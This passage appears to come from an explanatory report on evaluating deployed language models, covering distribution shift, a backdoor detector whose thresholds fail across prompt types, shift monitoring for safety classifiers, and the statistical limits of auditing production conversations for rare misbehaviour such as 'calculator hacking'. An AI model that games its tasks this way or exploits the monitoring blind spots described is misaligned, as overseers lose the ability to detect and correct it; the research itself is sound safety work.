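A language model's traffic changes with users, products and events, whereas the rules of chess stay fixed during an experiment. In the OpenAI data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between adjacent deployments, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A sample from last year can therefore be out of date even if the model is the same.

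A change in the type of prompt can make a detector's threshold wrong even when the detector still works. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The detector raises an alarm when a large model accepts unusually few of the words that a smaller model proposes. On normal prompts, the average acceptance rate was 0.83 for school mathematics and 0.68 for news summaries. A threshold set on mathematics could therefore give many false alarms on summaries, even though the detector separated normal from triggered summaries with an AUROC of 0.874.

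Software can monitor for such shifts. The system in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) detected 694 of 800 test shifts, with false alarm rates of 2% to 10% on matching unshifted data. But an alarm shows only that the classifier's scores have changed. Someone still has to label new examples to find out whether its accuracy has fallen.

Conversations have no complete list of possible states, and this is the hardest difference to overcome. A researcher can enumerate every position of a small chess endgame, or at least define strata that cover all legal positions, but nobody can list all the useful distinctions between conversations. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures become visible only under the full range of real use.

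Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 production conversations with GPT-5.4. They infer that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming their audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is a single, fairly common failure, calculator hacking, which the audit would have detected before GPT-5.1's release. Larger samples would help only gradually, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.
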